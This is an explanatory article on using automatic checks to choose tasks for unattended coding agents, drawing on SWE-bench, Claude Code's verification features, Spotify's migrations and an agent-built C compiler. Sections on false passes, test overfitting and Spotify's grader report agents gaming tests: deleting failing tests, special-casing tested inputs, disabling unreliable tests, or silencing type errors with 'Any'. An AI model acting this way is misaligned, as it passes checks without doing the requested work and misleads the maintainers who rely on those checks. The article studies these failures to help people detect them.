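# Automatic checks as the test for which software tasks to give unattended coding agents

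## What are unattended coding agents and automatic checks?

An unattended coding agent is an AI system that takes a written software task, edits and runs code without human guidance, and returns a proposed change. Examples include GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, Cognition's Devin, and cloud sessions of Anthropic's Claude Code, which Anthropic says keep running after the user closes the laptop. The agent usually submits the change as a pull request, which the project's maintainers can accept (merge) or reject.

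An automatic check is any program that returns pass or fail on a change without human judgement, such as a compiler or a test suite. A common rule is to give agents the tasks whose results a check can verify, for example making a failing test pass or getting a build to succeed, and to leave people the tasks that depend on taste, user experience or a feel for performance. Whether a task has a check is separate from how clearly it is specified and how long a person needs to review the result, although the three often go together.

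### One bug report, from assignment to merge

Django, a Python framework for building websites, tests new usernames against a pattern that allows letters, digits and a few symbols. Robert Grosse reported in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames* that the pattern also accepted a name ending in a newline, the invisible character that breaks a line. In the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, `^` marks the start of the text and `$` marks the end, but in Python `$` also matches just before a final newline. Grosse suggested the stricter markers `\A` and `\Z` and called the change trivial. Human volunteers fixed this bug, but suppose a maintainer had assigned it to Copilot instead.

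The maintainer first writes an issue or picks one that is clear enough. The agent then starts on its own. According to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot coding agent tasks*, it marks the issue with an eyes emoji, creates a branch (a separate line of edits that leaves the main code untouched), opens a draft pull request and begins a session. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes a session of at most 59 minutes in a temporary development environment, where the agent can explore the code, change it and run tests. In this example, the agent would find the pattern in two validators, one for plain English letters and one for all alphabets, and edit both. It runs any tests the project has and, according to GitHub, updates or writes tests as needed.

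"Unattended" at this stage means no step waits for a person, though someone may still read the session log or leave a comment that redirects the work. Since March 2026, the agent can also leave its edits on a branch without opening a pull request until a person has read them and decided to continue, as GitHub's *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) explains.

Most projects then run continuous integration (CI), a service that builds the software and runs its tests on every proposed change; "green" means that everything passed. With Copilot, this step is attended by default. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that the agent is treated like an outside contributor because CI jobs may hold passwords and access tokens, so CI waits until a person clicks a button. Until CI runs, the agent has only the results of the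 tests it ran in its own environment. Administrators can now turn off the approval requirement. Claude Code and Devin both offer a mode in which the agent monitors CI on its pull request and pushes a fix when something fails.

A person usually reviews the agent's work once it is done. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says that if a project requires approvals, the approval of whoever requested the work does not count, so a second person must review it. However, Anthropic's *Bringing automated preview, review, and merge to Claude Code on desktop* describes an optional setting that makes the agent try to merge a change once all checks pass, so nobody has to read the change unless the project requires an approval. Studies of agents in real projects often measure the merge rate, the share of closed pull requests that maintainers accept.

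A person reviewing the Django fix noticed a small gap in the new tests, which did not try a newline at the start of a name. The reviewer found this by reading the tests and could not have learned it from a passing result. The patch's writer then found that `^` already rejected such names, and put `^` back while keeping `\Z`. Django still uses `^[\w.@+-]+\Z`.

### What each kind of check establishes

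| Check | What it does | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler or build | Turns source code into a program or package | The code is well formed and its parts fit together |
| Type checker | Compares, without running the code, the kinds of value each part expects and receives | No part hands over a number where another expects text, as far as the type information reaches |
| Linter | Scans the code for style breaches and suspicious patterns | The code breaks none of the rules the project has switched on |
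| Unit test | Calls one small piece with chosen inputs | That piece gives the expected answer for those inputs |
| Integration test | Runs several pieces together, such as a sign-up form and its database | The pieces cooperate along that one path |

A build or a type checker would pass Django's code both before and after the fix, since both patterns are valid pieces of text. Only a test that submits a name ending in a newline can distinguish them. This is a reproduction test, which fails while the reported bug exists and passes once it is fixed. A regression test passes before a change and must still pass after it. Both terms describe a test's role in a particular change, so a unit test can be either, and a reproduction test for one change serves as a regression test for every later change. The test that the Django reviewer asked for would have been a regression test from the start, because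 the old pattern already rejected a leading newline.

A check gives a false pass when it accepts a change that does not do what the requester wanted, and a false fail when it rejects one that does. If an agent repaired only one of Django's two validators, and the test exercised only that one, the result would be a false pass. A test that compared the pattern character by character with Grosse's suggestion would have given a false fail to the version Django adopted, which works just as well. Test gaming, which many papers call reward hacking, means making a check pass without fulfilling the request, for example by deleting the failing test or by rejecting only the one name that the test tries. To detect it, researchers let the agent work against visible tests and then judge the result with held-out tests, which the agent never sees.

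### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Much of the research on coding agents measures success the way SWE-bench does, a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests. To build it, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's test files. They then added each pull request's new tests to the old code and ran the tests before and after applying the human fix. Requiring at least one test to go from failing to passing left 2,294 tasks.

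The two runs also sort the tests. Those that went from fail to pass are the task's reproduction tests, and those that passed both times are its regression tests. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and never the tests. To grade its patch, a script restores the old code, adds the hidden tests, applies the patch and runs everything. Write F for the fail-to-pass tests and P for the pass-to-pass tests:

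resolved = 1 if the patch applies and every test in F ∪ P passes; otherwise resolved = 0

A missing test counts as failed, and the benchmark score is the percentage of tasks resolved, with no partial credit. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) follows the same protocol and treats a half-finished fix, a fix that breaks something else and a failure to produce any patch as the same outcome. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, so often only one test checks whether the patch did what the issue asked.

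*Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists later benchmarks that extend the approach to Java, interface bugs that come with images, and whole new features.

The hidden tests have proved an unreliable measure, because developers wrote them to confirm one particular fix. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks. They flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague descriptions. One task required a warning message in exact words that the issue never mentioned. OpenAI dropped a task if any one of three annotators saw a serious problem, and published 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified.

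OpenAI gave up on that set too. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers re-examined 138 tasks that one of the company's models had not solved consistently and found material faults in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 tasks, or a sixth of the full set, and the fraction among the remaining tasks is unknown. Models had also seen some of the answers in training. Given little more than the task's identification number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the corrected pattern for the Django username bug, which is one of the 500 tasks. OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the successor's tasks are broken. Most of those faults produce false fails, but human reviewers identified thin tests, which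 let incomplete fixes through, as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. A SWE-bench-style score therefore counts patches that pass a particular set of tests, and those tests can reject correct work or accept incomplete work.

### Four ways in which checks differ

A check's usefulness to an agent working alone depends on whether the agent can run it, how quickly it returns a result, whether the result is the same each time, and how much of the request it covers.

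It is easy to overlook whether the agent can run the checks itself. SWE-bench deliberately hides its tests from the agent, and for security, some CI services wait for a person to click before they run checks. More often the agent lacks a package or permission, and Cognition (2025) advises teams to teach the agent how to run the usual checks and to make sure it has the packages and access rights it needs. If only the maintainers can run a check, they can still use it to judge the finished work, but the agent cannot use it to correct mistakes along the way.

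Automatic checks vary widely in speed. A type checker may finish in seconds. Anthropic contrasts CI, which returns results within minutes, with a human tester, who reports after a day or more, and with production use, where a fault can take weeks to show. Under Copilot's 59-minute limit, a 20-minute test suite can run twice in full, which leaves 19 minutes for all other work.

Repeatability means the same change gets the same verdict every time. OpenAI found SWE-bench tests that failed because of the operating system or Python version, regardless of the patch, and it worked with the benchmark's creators on a new grading system that runs in containers, which are sealed copies of a fixed software environment. Model graders, which are AI models that judge work against written criteria and return a score or a verdict, are less repeatable because two runs on the same change may disagree.

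Coverage is the hardest of the four to judge from outside, because a passing check looks the same however much it tests. In one SWE-bench task, a function in SymPy, a Python library for algebra, crashed on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The test runs the function on that expression and checks the answer, and annotators gave the test their best rating. The tests for another SymPy task cover too much. The task description mentions one fault, but the tests come from a pull request that fixed three, so a model can fix the described fault and still fail. A successful build checks almost nothing that either issue requested.

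### The rule in its strongest form

The strongest version of the rule would be that a task suits an unattended agent if and only if a machine can pass or fail the result. Under this version, people would give agents every task that has such a check and keep the rest for themselves.

Cognition comes closest to the first claim. Its guide for large company projects, *Best Practices*, says that Devin "must have a clear success/failure verification mechanism" and lists four acceptable ones: running tests, building the code, CI checks or a custom script. Elsewhere Cognition warns that Devin "cannot confidently complete tasks" without defined validation steps. Cognition's general guide, *When to Use Devin*, is milder. It first asks whether the user can describe clear success criteria, and says that tasks with test suites, CI checks or verifiable outcomes give the best results. Its examples are passing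 tests, green CI and "matching an existing pattern", the last of which may well need a person to check. Cognition's *Introducing Devin* likewise asks users to make tasks easy to verify, for instance by checking that CI passes.

The second claim, that a check is enough, does not appear in any of these guides. Cognition also wants each task to have sufficient context and a limited size, which is three hours of human work in its general guide and 90 minutes in its guide for large projects. For large projects, it still calls for human review before each piece is merged.

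According to Anthropic, a check that the agent can run is what lets a person walk away from a session. Anthropic's *Use Claude Code in the cloud* gives the example of limiting a search service to 100 requests per minute for each user key, with the agent writing the tests first and then the code to pass them. But the article also recommends cloud sessions for updating a changelog, the list of what changed between two releases, because the job is tedious and raises few questions. No program decides whether the agent has sorted the entries sensibly. GitHub includes user interface updates in the work it suggests for Copilot, so the companies also don't agree on whether to keep such tasks for people.

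All of this advice comes from companies that sell the agents. Anthropic calls its practices proven based on the experience of its own teams and other engineers, and Cognition's guides give no success rates for tasks with and without a check. The companies also recommend combining a check with a small task, a clear description and plenty of context, so a team that does all of this and gets good pull requests cannot tell from the result alone how much the check contributed.

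## Why would a pass-or-fail signal help an agent nobody is watching?

A check can help an unattended agent in four ways. While the agent works, a failing test shows that something is still wrong and often where. The agent can also keep working until the check passes, then stop. Whoever accepts the change can use the result as evidence. And AI companies use checks as a reward when they train models.

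One test for Django's username bug could do all four jobs, but many checks are good at one and poor at another. SWE-bench's hidden tests provide evidence but give the agent no feedback. An agent can get feedback from a test it writes itself, but that test is weaker evidence. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bug that occurs only when a function receives an empty list. An agent that overlooks this case may write both its fix and its test for ordinary lists, so the test passes even though the bug remains.

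### How Claude Code enforces a check

According to Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, Claude stops when the work looks done. Without a check, it can rely only on its own impression, so every mistake remains until a person notices it. With a check it can run, the agent does the work, reads the result and tries again until the check passes. The check can be a test suite, a build, a script that compares output with a saved example, or a screenshot to compare with a design.

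The simplest method is to name the check in the prompt. This works on any task, but the agent doing the work still decides whether to run the check and whether the result is good enough. Claude Code also has three stricter methods.

The `/goal` command takes a condition, such as "all tests in test/auth pass". After each turn, a small, fast model reads the condition and the conversation and decides whether the condition is met, not yet met or impossible. If it is not yet met, the agent gets a short reason and starts another turn. Anthropic warns that this second model doesn't run commands or open files, so it can judge only what the agent has put in the conversation. Anthropic therefore advises users to name one measurable end state, how the agent should prove it, and anything that must not change along the way, such as other test files.

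A Stop hook is a script that Claude Code runs whenever the agent finishes responding. It can run the tests itself, so it doesn't depend on the agent's account of them. Anthropic's guide to hooks describes several limits:

- The script must return exit code 2 to block the agent, or send an equivalent structured message. On most events, Claude Code treats other failure codes as a fault in the hook and carries on. A script that merely passes along the code 1 that many test programs return on failure may therefore not block anything.
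- Claude Code overrides the hook after eight consecutive blocks with no action by the agent in between, which prevents an endless loop. Users can raise this limit.
- The script has ten minutes to finish by default, so a 20-minute test suite needs a longer allowance.

After an override, the turn ends with a warning even though the check is still failing, so a finished session does not prove that the check passed.

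The third method is to have a second model review the work. The reviewer sees the changed lines and the criteria but not the reasoning behind the change, so the agent does not grade itself. Anthropic cautions that a reviewer asked to find gaps will usually report some even in sound work. An agent that tries to fix every reported gap adds needless code and tests for cases that cannot happen. Anthropic suggests limiting the reviewer to problems with correctness or the stated requirements.

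Teams can also write down checks that they now do by hand. Anthropic's *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* (2026) gives the example of rejecting any database change that drops a column without first moving its data. General linters don't include this rule, but a team can write a check for it and run it on every pull request.

Anthropic recommends that the agent show the command it ran and the output as evidence, instead of just reporting success. Reading this is faster than repeating the test, and it works for sessions nobody watched. However, a check becomes weaker evidence once the agent has used it for feedback, because the agent may have revised its patch until the test passed without making the patch correct. It cannot do this with a held-out test. Even so, a pass on held-out tests does not mean that maintainers would merge the change, as later sections show.

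### Verifier's law is a claim about training

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. The reason is reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model makes many attempts and the training makes rewarded attempts more likely. A program that checks answers can give out these rewards without any human work. Wei lists five conditions that make a task suitable:

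1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. The check can handle many solutions at once.
4. The result closely tracks the quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions by quality, not just pass or fail them.

Most benchmarks do not meet the last condition, but Wei points out that averaging many pass-or-fail results gives a graded score. Andrej Karpathy similarly argues that a model can practise a task if it can start again, make many attempts and receive an automatic reward for each.

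As support, Wei observes that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. He also notes that a benchmark that was hard to verify would struggle to become popular. This makes the evidence weaker than it seems, because there are few such benchmarks to compare with.

Even if verifier's law is true, it does not settle which task to delegate, because it concerns kinds of task that a company can train on, while a maintainer has one particular task in one codebase. A model that practised on thousands of checked bug fixes might repair Django's username pattern even if Django had no tests. Adding a test to a task in an obscure in-house language does not give the model practice it never had. A 20-minute test suite is too slow for Wei's second condition but fast enough for judging one change. Verifier's law is therefore a reason to delegate tasks that resemble what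 models practised on. A check on the task at hand is useful because it gives the agent feedback, shows when to stop and provides evidence about the result.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, found that random errors in a check mostly slow learning during training. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and the model still scored 72.02% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. Errors that the model can learn to trigger are much more harmful. In another experiment, a checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", and the model ended with 0.6% of its answers correct, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. Training with a faulty check can thus teach a model to game tests, which a later section covers.

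### Is checking easier than doing?

Much of the appeal of verifier's law comes from tasks that are far easier to check than to do, such as a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve and little time to check. Critics object that this is not true of tasks in general and only seems so because people think of examples where checking is easy. The computer science class NP involves the same selection, because it is roughly the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most researchers believe that some of these problems are much harder to solve than to check, but that belief doesn't cover problems outside the class, where checking can be harder than doing. For example, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a single word, but no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it stops.

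A customer can refuse work that is hard to check. If a contractor delivers code with tangled loops that may never stop, the customer can send it back and ask for something simpler. The contractor can also supply proof. For example, it is normally hard to confirm that a huge number is the product of exactly two primes, but easy if the person who made the number also provides the primes. A maintainer who asks an agent for a small patch and a reproduction test is likewise asking for work that is easy to check.

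This reply works better for claims about one case than for claims about all cases. Someone who reports a security hole can demonstrate it by breaking in. The claim that a program has no security holes covers every possible input, so no single demonstration can establish it. In the Django example, a test can show whether the validator now rejects one name with a newline at the end, but not whether it treats every name correctly. A formal proof can cover all inputs, but first someone must state exactly what the program should do, which can take as much work as writing the program.

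Wei accepts that checking work is not always quicker than doing it. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do, following someone else's data-processing code can take as long as writing it, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing one. He says people can do some of the checking work in advance. Once a programmer has written thorough tests, anyone can check any number of solutions quickly. Writing those tests is worth the effort in training, when an agent makes many attempts, or when the tests will protect the code for years. It may not be worth it for a one-time change that a person could review in five minutes.

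The objection therefore doesn't refute verifier's law for tasks that really are easy to verify, but it rules out the general assumption that checking an agent's work will take less effort than doing it.

### How many accepted changes are right?

The value of a green result depends on how often the agent is right as well as on how often the check is wrong. Let s be the chance that one attempt is right, a the false-pass rate (the share of wrong changes that pass) and b the false-fail rate (the share of right changes that fail). An attempt is right and passes with probability s(1−b), and it is wrong and passes with probability (1−s)a. Therefore:

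share of accepted changes that are right = s(1−b) / [s(1−b) + (1−s)a]

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes and gets 30% of them right (s = 0.3), and the check rejects 5% of the right ones (b = 0.05). Then 285 of the 300 right changes pass. If the check accepts 5% of the wrong changes (a = 0.05), 35 of the 700 wrong changes also pass, so 285 of the 320 accepted changes are right, or about 89%. If it accepts 40% of the wrong changes (a = 0.4), 280 of them pass, and only about 50% of the accepted changes are right. That is still better than the 30% the agent gets right without any check.

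A check's false-pass rate depends on which model wrote the code, because stronger models make mistakes that are harder to catch. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) compared 17 models on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, and used a larger set of tests to determine which solutions were right. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong solutions from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from the much stronger GPT-4o.

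This does not make a passing result from a strong model less trustworthy, because a strong model makes fewer mistakes. With s = 0.9, a = 0.31 and b = 0.05, more than 96% of accepted changes are right. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that passing solutions were more often wrong when they came from weaker models.

False fails mainly waste good work. *Veritas* (2026) tested checks written by AI agents on 33 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Most of the agents' checks accepted fewer than half of the benchmark's own reference solutions, though cases where a check gave no verdict counted as not accepting. In the example with a = 0.05, raising the false-fail rate b from 0.05 to 0.55 nearly halves the share of attempts that pass, from 32% to 17%, while the share of accepted changes that are right falls from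 89% to 79%. If the agent has only one attempt, such a check can do more harm than good. Iyengar found that filtering single attempts on SWE-bench Verified with a model grader lowered the share of tasks solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the grader rejected correct patches and the agent could not try again.

### What happens with five attempts

A stopping rule gives the agent more attempts. Suppose it makes up to five independent attempts and stops at the first pass. If p is the chance that one attempt passes, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − (1−p)⁵. Multiplying this by the share of passing changes that are wrong gives the chance of ending with a wrong change that passed. Iyengar derives the same kind of formula for any number of attempts.

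| Outcome, with s = 0.3 and b = 0.05 | a = 0.05 | a = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt: wrong but green | 3.5% | 28% |
| Five attempts: some green result | 85% | 98% |
| Five attempts: ends right and green | 76% | 50% |
| Five attempts: ends wrong but green | 9% | 49% |
| Five attempts: nothing passes | 15% | 2% |

With the better check, the extra attempts raise the chance of a correct accepted change from 28.5% to 76%, and in most of the remaining cases nothing passes, so a person knows to step in. With the weaker check, the agent almost always produces a change that passes, but that change is wrong about half the time. More attempts cannot fix this, because they make a pass more likely without changing the share of passing changes that are correct, which stays at 89% with the better check and 50% with the weaker one.

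Whether to allow more attempts therefore depends on how much harm a wrong accepted change does. Stroebl and colleagues scored each correct accepted solution as a gain of 1 and tried various penalties for wrong ones. If the penalty is 2, each green result from the weaker check loses half a point on average, so the best number of attempts is zero. They found that the best number was often below ten, even when the attempts themselves carried no penalty.

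The table assumes that all tasks are equally hard, but real tasks vary, which is another reason to distrust late successes. Suppose the agent has a 60% chance of success on half of the tasks and no chance on the other half, which still averages 30%. With the better check, 89% of the changes accepted on a first attempt are right, as before. But after up to five attempts, only 48% of tasks end with a correct green result and 13% end with a wrong one. A green result that first appears on the fifth attempt is right only 28% of the time, because most of the tasks still failing by then are ones the agent cannot do.

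Some tasks are much harder for a model than others. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved a set of 128 mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have solved 96% of them. Ten attempts actually solved 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

### When the agent reads the failure messages

Coding agents usually revise their work after a failure instead of starting again, so their attempts are not independent. A failure message can make the next attempt more likely to be right, because the agent learns what it missed. It can also raise the false-pass rate, because the agent aims at the visible test and stops at the first change that passes it. The formula applies to a single round, but the values of s and a change between rounds, so multiplying the same numbers five times would give the wrong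 result for five rounds.

In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) checked whether patches that passed a model-generated test also passed the benchmark's own tests. They used 449 tasks, with tests generated from the issue. On the first try, 229 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches passed their generated test, but 50 of these (21.8%) failed the benchmark's tests. For the other 220 tasks, the model was shown the failures and could revise the patch or the test up to 15 times. This produced 22 more patches that passed their generated test, of which 14 (64%) failed the benchmark's tests.

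In one case, Django's admin pages displayed stored JSON data in the wrong format. The generated test used one simple value, which the revised patch displayed correctly. But for data that could not be converted to JSON, the patch showed an empty placeholder instead of the original data, which the hidden test required.

Task difficulty may explain much of the rise from 21.8% to 64%, so the rise does not show that reading test failures caused the errors. The model had already failed these tasks once, so they were probably harder. When the researchers hid the test and gave the model only the verdict and some other clues, 13 of 18 passing patches were still wrong. The 64% figure also comes from a small sample of 22 patches by an older model.

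Tao and colleagues tested more directly whether the quality of the feedback matters, and found that a bad test can be worse than none. One agent wrote a test from the issue, and a second agent could revise its patch up to five times but could not change the test. The second agent solved 61.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without any test, 57.3% with tests from the same underlying model, and 65.3% with tests from the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. Only 22.2% of the weaker model's tests failed on the original code and passed on the human fix, so many of them probably steered the agent towards the wrong behaviour.

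Whether reading failures works better than starting again also depends on the model. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that small models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters did best when they made fresh attempts without seeing their earlier code, and that the content of the error messages made no measurable difference. At 7 billion parameters, fresh attempts and revision worked about equally well. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) compared five rounds of revision with five fresh attempts on HumanEval. With revision, the three stronger models did at least as well, and all four models used fewer tokens (the units of text that models process). However, the fresh attempts also used more randomness in generating text, so the comparison does not isolate the value of the error messages. Anthropic combines the two approaches in its advice for Claude Code, which is to clear the session after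 two failed corrections and start again with a better prompt that includes what the failures revealed.

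## Which software tasks come with a usable check?

When a build breaks, rerunning the command that failed tests the repair, so the task comes with a check. Most tasks don't come with a complete check. The existing checks may cover only part of what the requester wants, or someone may have to write a check before an agent can start.

The table lists seven common kinds of task. A dependency is an outside library that a project relies on, and a port is a rewrite of a program in another language.

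| Task | Usual check | What a pass covers | What it leaves unexamined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a reported bug | A reproduction test and the existing tests | The reported case works and tested behaviour is intact | Similar inputs, and whether the patch removed the cause or only the symptom |
| Repair a broken build or CI run | The command that failed | The software builds, or the job finishes | Whether the repaired part still does its job |
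| Upgrade a dependency | The build and existing tests, with the new version | The code works wherever the tests reach | Changed behaviour in untested code |
| Repeat one change across many files | A search for the old pattern, then each component's build and tests | No old calls remain and each component builds | Components with few tests, and edits nobody asked for |
| Port a program | The old program's tests, or a comparison of both programs' output | Both give the same output for the inputs tried | Other inputs, speed and readability |
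| Clean up type or lint errors | The type checker or linter | The warnings are gone | Whether the code behaves as before, and whether the underlying problem remains |
| Write missing tests | A run of the new tests | The tests agree with the current code | Whether they would fail if the code were wrong |

A bug report often describes the fault in words, so someone must first write a test that reproduces it. If the agent writes the test, it may get it wrong, as the weaker model in the *ExecCritic* experiment mostly did. A broken build needs no new test, but a successful build is weak evidence that the fix is right. Suppose a library removes a function for reading dates, and a program that calls it no longer compiles. The program would build again whether the agent switched to the replacement function, wrote its own, or deleted the feature that needed dates.

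The risk with upgrades is that code still compiles but behaves differently. Suppose the new version of a networking library waits 10 seconds for a reply instead of 60. The project's tests use a fake server that answers at once, so they pass, but users with slow connections start to see errors.

Ports are unusual in that the old program can supply the expected answer for any input, so a team can compare the two programs on as many inputs as it likes. But the comparison treats the old program's bugs as correct. For example, Django's old username pattern accepted names ending in a newline, because `$` in Python also matches just before a final newline. In JavaScript, `$` matches only at the very end of the text by default. If an agent copied the pattern into JavaScript, the new validator would correctly reject such a name, and the comparison would report a fault.

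Progress on type and lint clean-up is easy to count, which makes it attractive work to give agents. Cognition recommends giving its agent Devin large backlogs of issues from SonarQube, a program that scans code for faults. But an agent can remove a warning without fixing the fault, for example by labelling a Python value `Any`, which turns off most type checking for it.

### Spotify's migrations

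Spotify has thousands of software components and often needs to make the same change in many of them. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) describes the checks the company built for its coding agent, which staff call Honk. Separate software chooses the checks that fit each component. If it finds a `pom.xml` file, for example, it uses Maven, a build tool for Java. The agent can request verification without any details of how the checks work. It gets back a short success message or the most relevant error lines, so it doesn't have to learn each build system or read pages of output. All relevant formatting, build and test checks run before the agent opens a pull request, and it can't open one if any check fails. With Claude Code, Spotify enforces this through a Stop hook.

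Spotify ranks the possible failures by harm. If the agent produces no pull request, someone may have to make the change by hand, which the company calls a minor annoyance. A pull request that fails CI wastes an engineer's time. The most serious failure is a wrong change that passes CI, because reviewers can hardly spot it among thousands of similar ones. Spotify says the last two failures can happen when a component has few or no tests, or when the agent changes things outside the request or cannot work out how to run the builds and tests.

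Spotify added a model grader to catch edits outside the request. After the other checks have finished, the grader compares the changed lines with the original prompt. It rejected about a quarter of thousands of sessions, most often because the agent had gone beyond its instructions, such as by restructuring code or disabling unreliable tests. The agent was able to correct its work in half of those cases, so about one session in eight still failed the check. Spotify had not yet evaluated the grader, so some of the rejections may have been wrong.

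Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* reports that the company's latest Java migration across its backend services took three days, and that one engineer can now do in a few days work that used to take hundreds of teams weeks or months. Part four of Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* series covers a migration of thousands of dataset users to new dataset versions, which saved an estimated 10 engineering weeks. These figures measure speed, and Spotify does not report how many merged changes later turned out to be wrong.

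Spotify has also merged more than 2.5 million automated maintenance pull requests, the vast majority without a person involved. Most of them probably came from fixed scripts rather than AI agents, because Spotify's migration system ran on scripts for years before the company added a model. The agent's own count in November 2025 was more than 1,500, according to the title of Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025). The scripts handled simple changes well but broke down on complex ones, such as replacing calls to an old interface, because they ran across thousands of components and met every unusual case. The total shows that a company can rely on automatic checks to merge simple changes, but the same checks may not be enough for the harder changes that Spotify now gives to an agent.

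Checks were only one of the conditions. Most of Spotify's backend services use the same technology and similar design patterns, and the company finds that agents do measurably worse in its less uniform codebases. It has made some of its design preferences checkable by turning them into lint rules, so an agent that picks a discouraged pattern gets an immediate error and corrects itself.

Cognition advises customers to divide a migration into independent pieces, such as single files or modules, and recommends against migrations in which everything must change at once. In those, the build may fail until the last file is done, so it can't be used to check any one file. Cognition also warns that small error rates add up. If every change in a 2,000-component migration passed its checks but 2% were wrong, 40 components would be faulty, and no failing check would show reviewers which ones.

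### A compiler built against existing tests

A C compiler, which translates C programs into machine instructions, has ready-made checks about as good as those of any large program, because C has large test suites, plenty of open-source programs to compile, and established compilers to compare with. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes giving the task to 16 copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They worked without internet access for two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. Each agent ran in an endless loop in which it claimed a task by writing a small text file, merged its work with the others' and picked the next task.

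Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the environment the agents worked in. He writes that the check must be nearly perfect, "otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem". He collected compiler test suites, wrote build scripts for open-source programs, and designed new tests whenever he saw a new kind of mistake. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so he added a CI pipeline with stricter enforcement. To suit the agents, the tests print only a few lines, because long output crowds out other information in a model's working memory. A fast option runs a random 1% or 10% of the tests, because an agent left alone would spend hours on the full set.

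At first, each agent could pick a different failing test. This stopped working when they reached the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, because compiling it is a single task that passes or fails as a whole. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler. A script compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random remainder with Claude's compiler:

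1. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files that Claude's compiler had handled.
2. If it failed, the script recompiled some of those files with GCC to narrow down the fault.
3. Each agent could then work on a different bug in different files.

Some faults appeared only when two particular files were combined, so finding them took a further search for pairs of files. Using GCC gave each agent its own smaller check without changing what counted as success.

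The finished compiler has 100,000 lines of code and can build a working Linux 6.9 for three families of processor. It passes 99% of most compiler test suites. It also has several faults that those passes did not reveal:

- It is not yet a drop-in replacement for a real compiler, because it fails on some projects.
- The programs it produces run less efficiently than GCC's do with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. A later section covers speed as a goal.
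- On one processor family, Linux needs a small piece of 16-bit start-up code of at most 32 kilobytes. Claude's version exceeded 60, so the compiler calls GCC for that step.
- Carlini rates the code as reasonable but far below what an expert would write.

In *The Claude C Compiler*, Willison describes a review of the compiler by Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM. Lattner was generally impressed and compared it to a competent textbook implementation by a strong undergraduate team. No test suite measured that level of quality, so judging it took a specialist who read the code.

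The compiler shows what agents can do with excellent checks, and most projects have nothing close to them. The $20,000 also excludes Carlini's time, most of which he spent improving the checks.

### Missing tests need a check of their own

If the task is to write tests, running them is a poor check, because a test that examines nothing also passes. Many teams measure coverage, the share of the code's lines that run during the tests, but a line can run without any test examining its result. Mutation testing directly checks whether the tests detect wrong results. A tool plants small faults in the code, one at a time, and reruns the tests after each. The mutation score is the share of planted faults that make at least one test fail.

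Take a shop that charges 5 for delivery, but nothing for members or for orders of 50 or more:

```python
def delivery_fee(total, member):
    if member or total >= 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

An agent writes two tests, both for non-members. An order of 80 should cost 0 to deliver, and an order of 20 should cost 5. Both pass, and between them they run every line, so coverage is 100%. Now plant five faults:

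| Planted fault | Test that fails |
|---|---|
| `>= 50` becomes `> 50` | None |
| `or` becomes `and` | Order of 80 |
| The code ignores membership | None |
| `return 0` becomes `return 5` | Order of 80 |
| `return 5` becomes `return 0` | Order of 20 |

The tests catch three of the five faults, a score of 60%. The two uncaught faults show which test cases are missing. Adding a test with a non-member's order of exactly 50 catches the first, and adding one with a member's order of 20 catches the second, raising the score to 100%.

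A perfect score is not always possible, because some planted changes don't affect what the code does. If totals are whole numbers, `total > 49` behaves the same as `total >= 50`, so no test can distinguish them. A high score also doesn't mean the code is right. If the shop had meant free delivery to start at 40, tests written from the code would pass with the wrong threshold and fail when someone corrected it.

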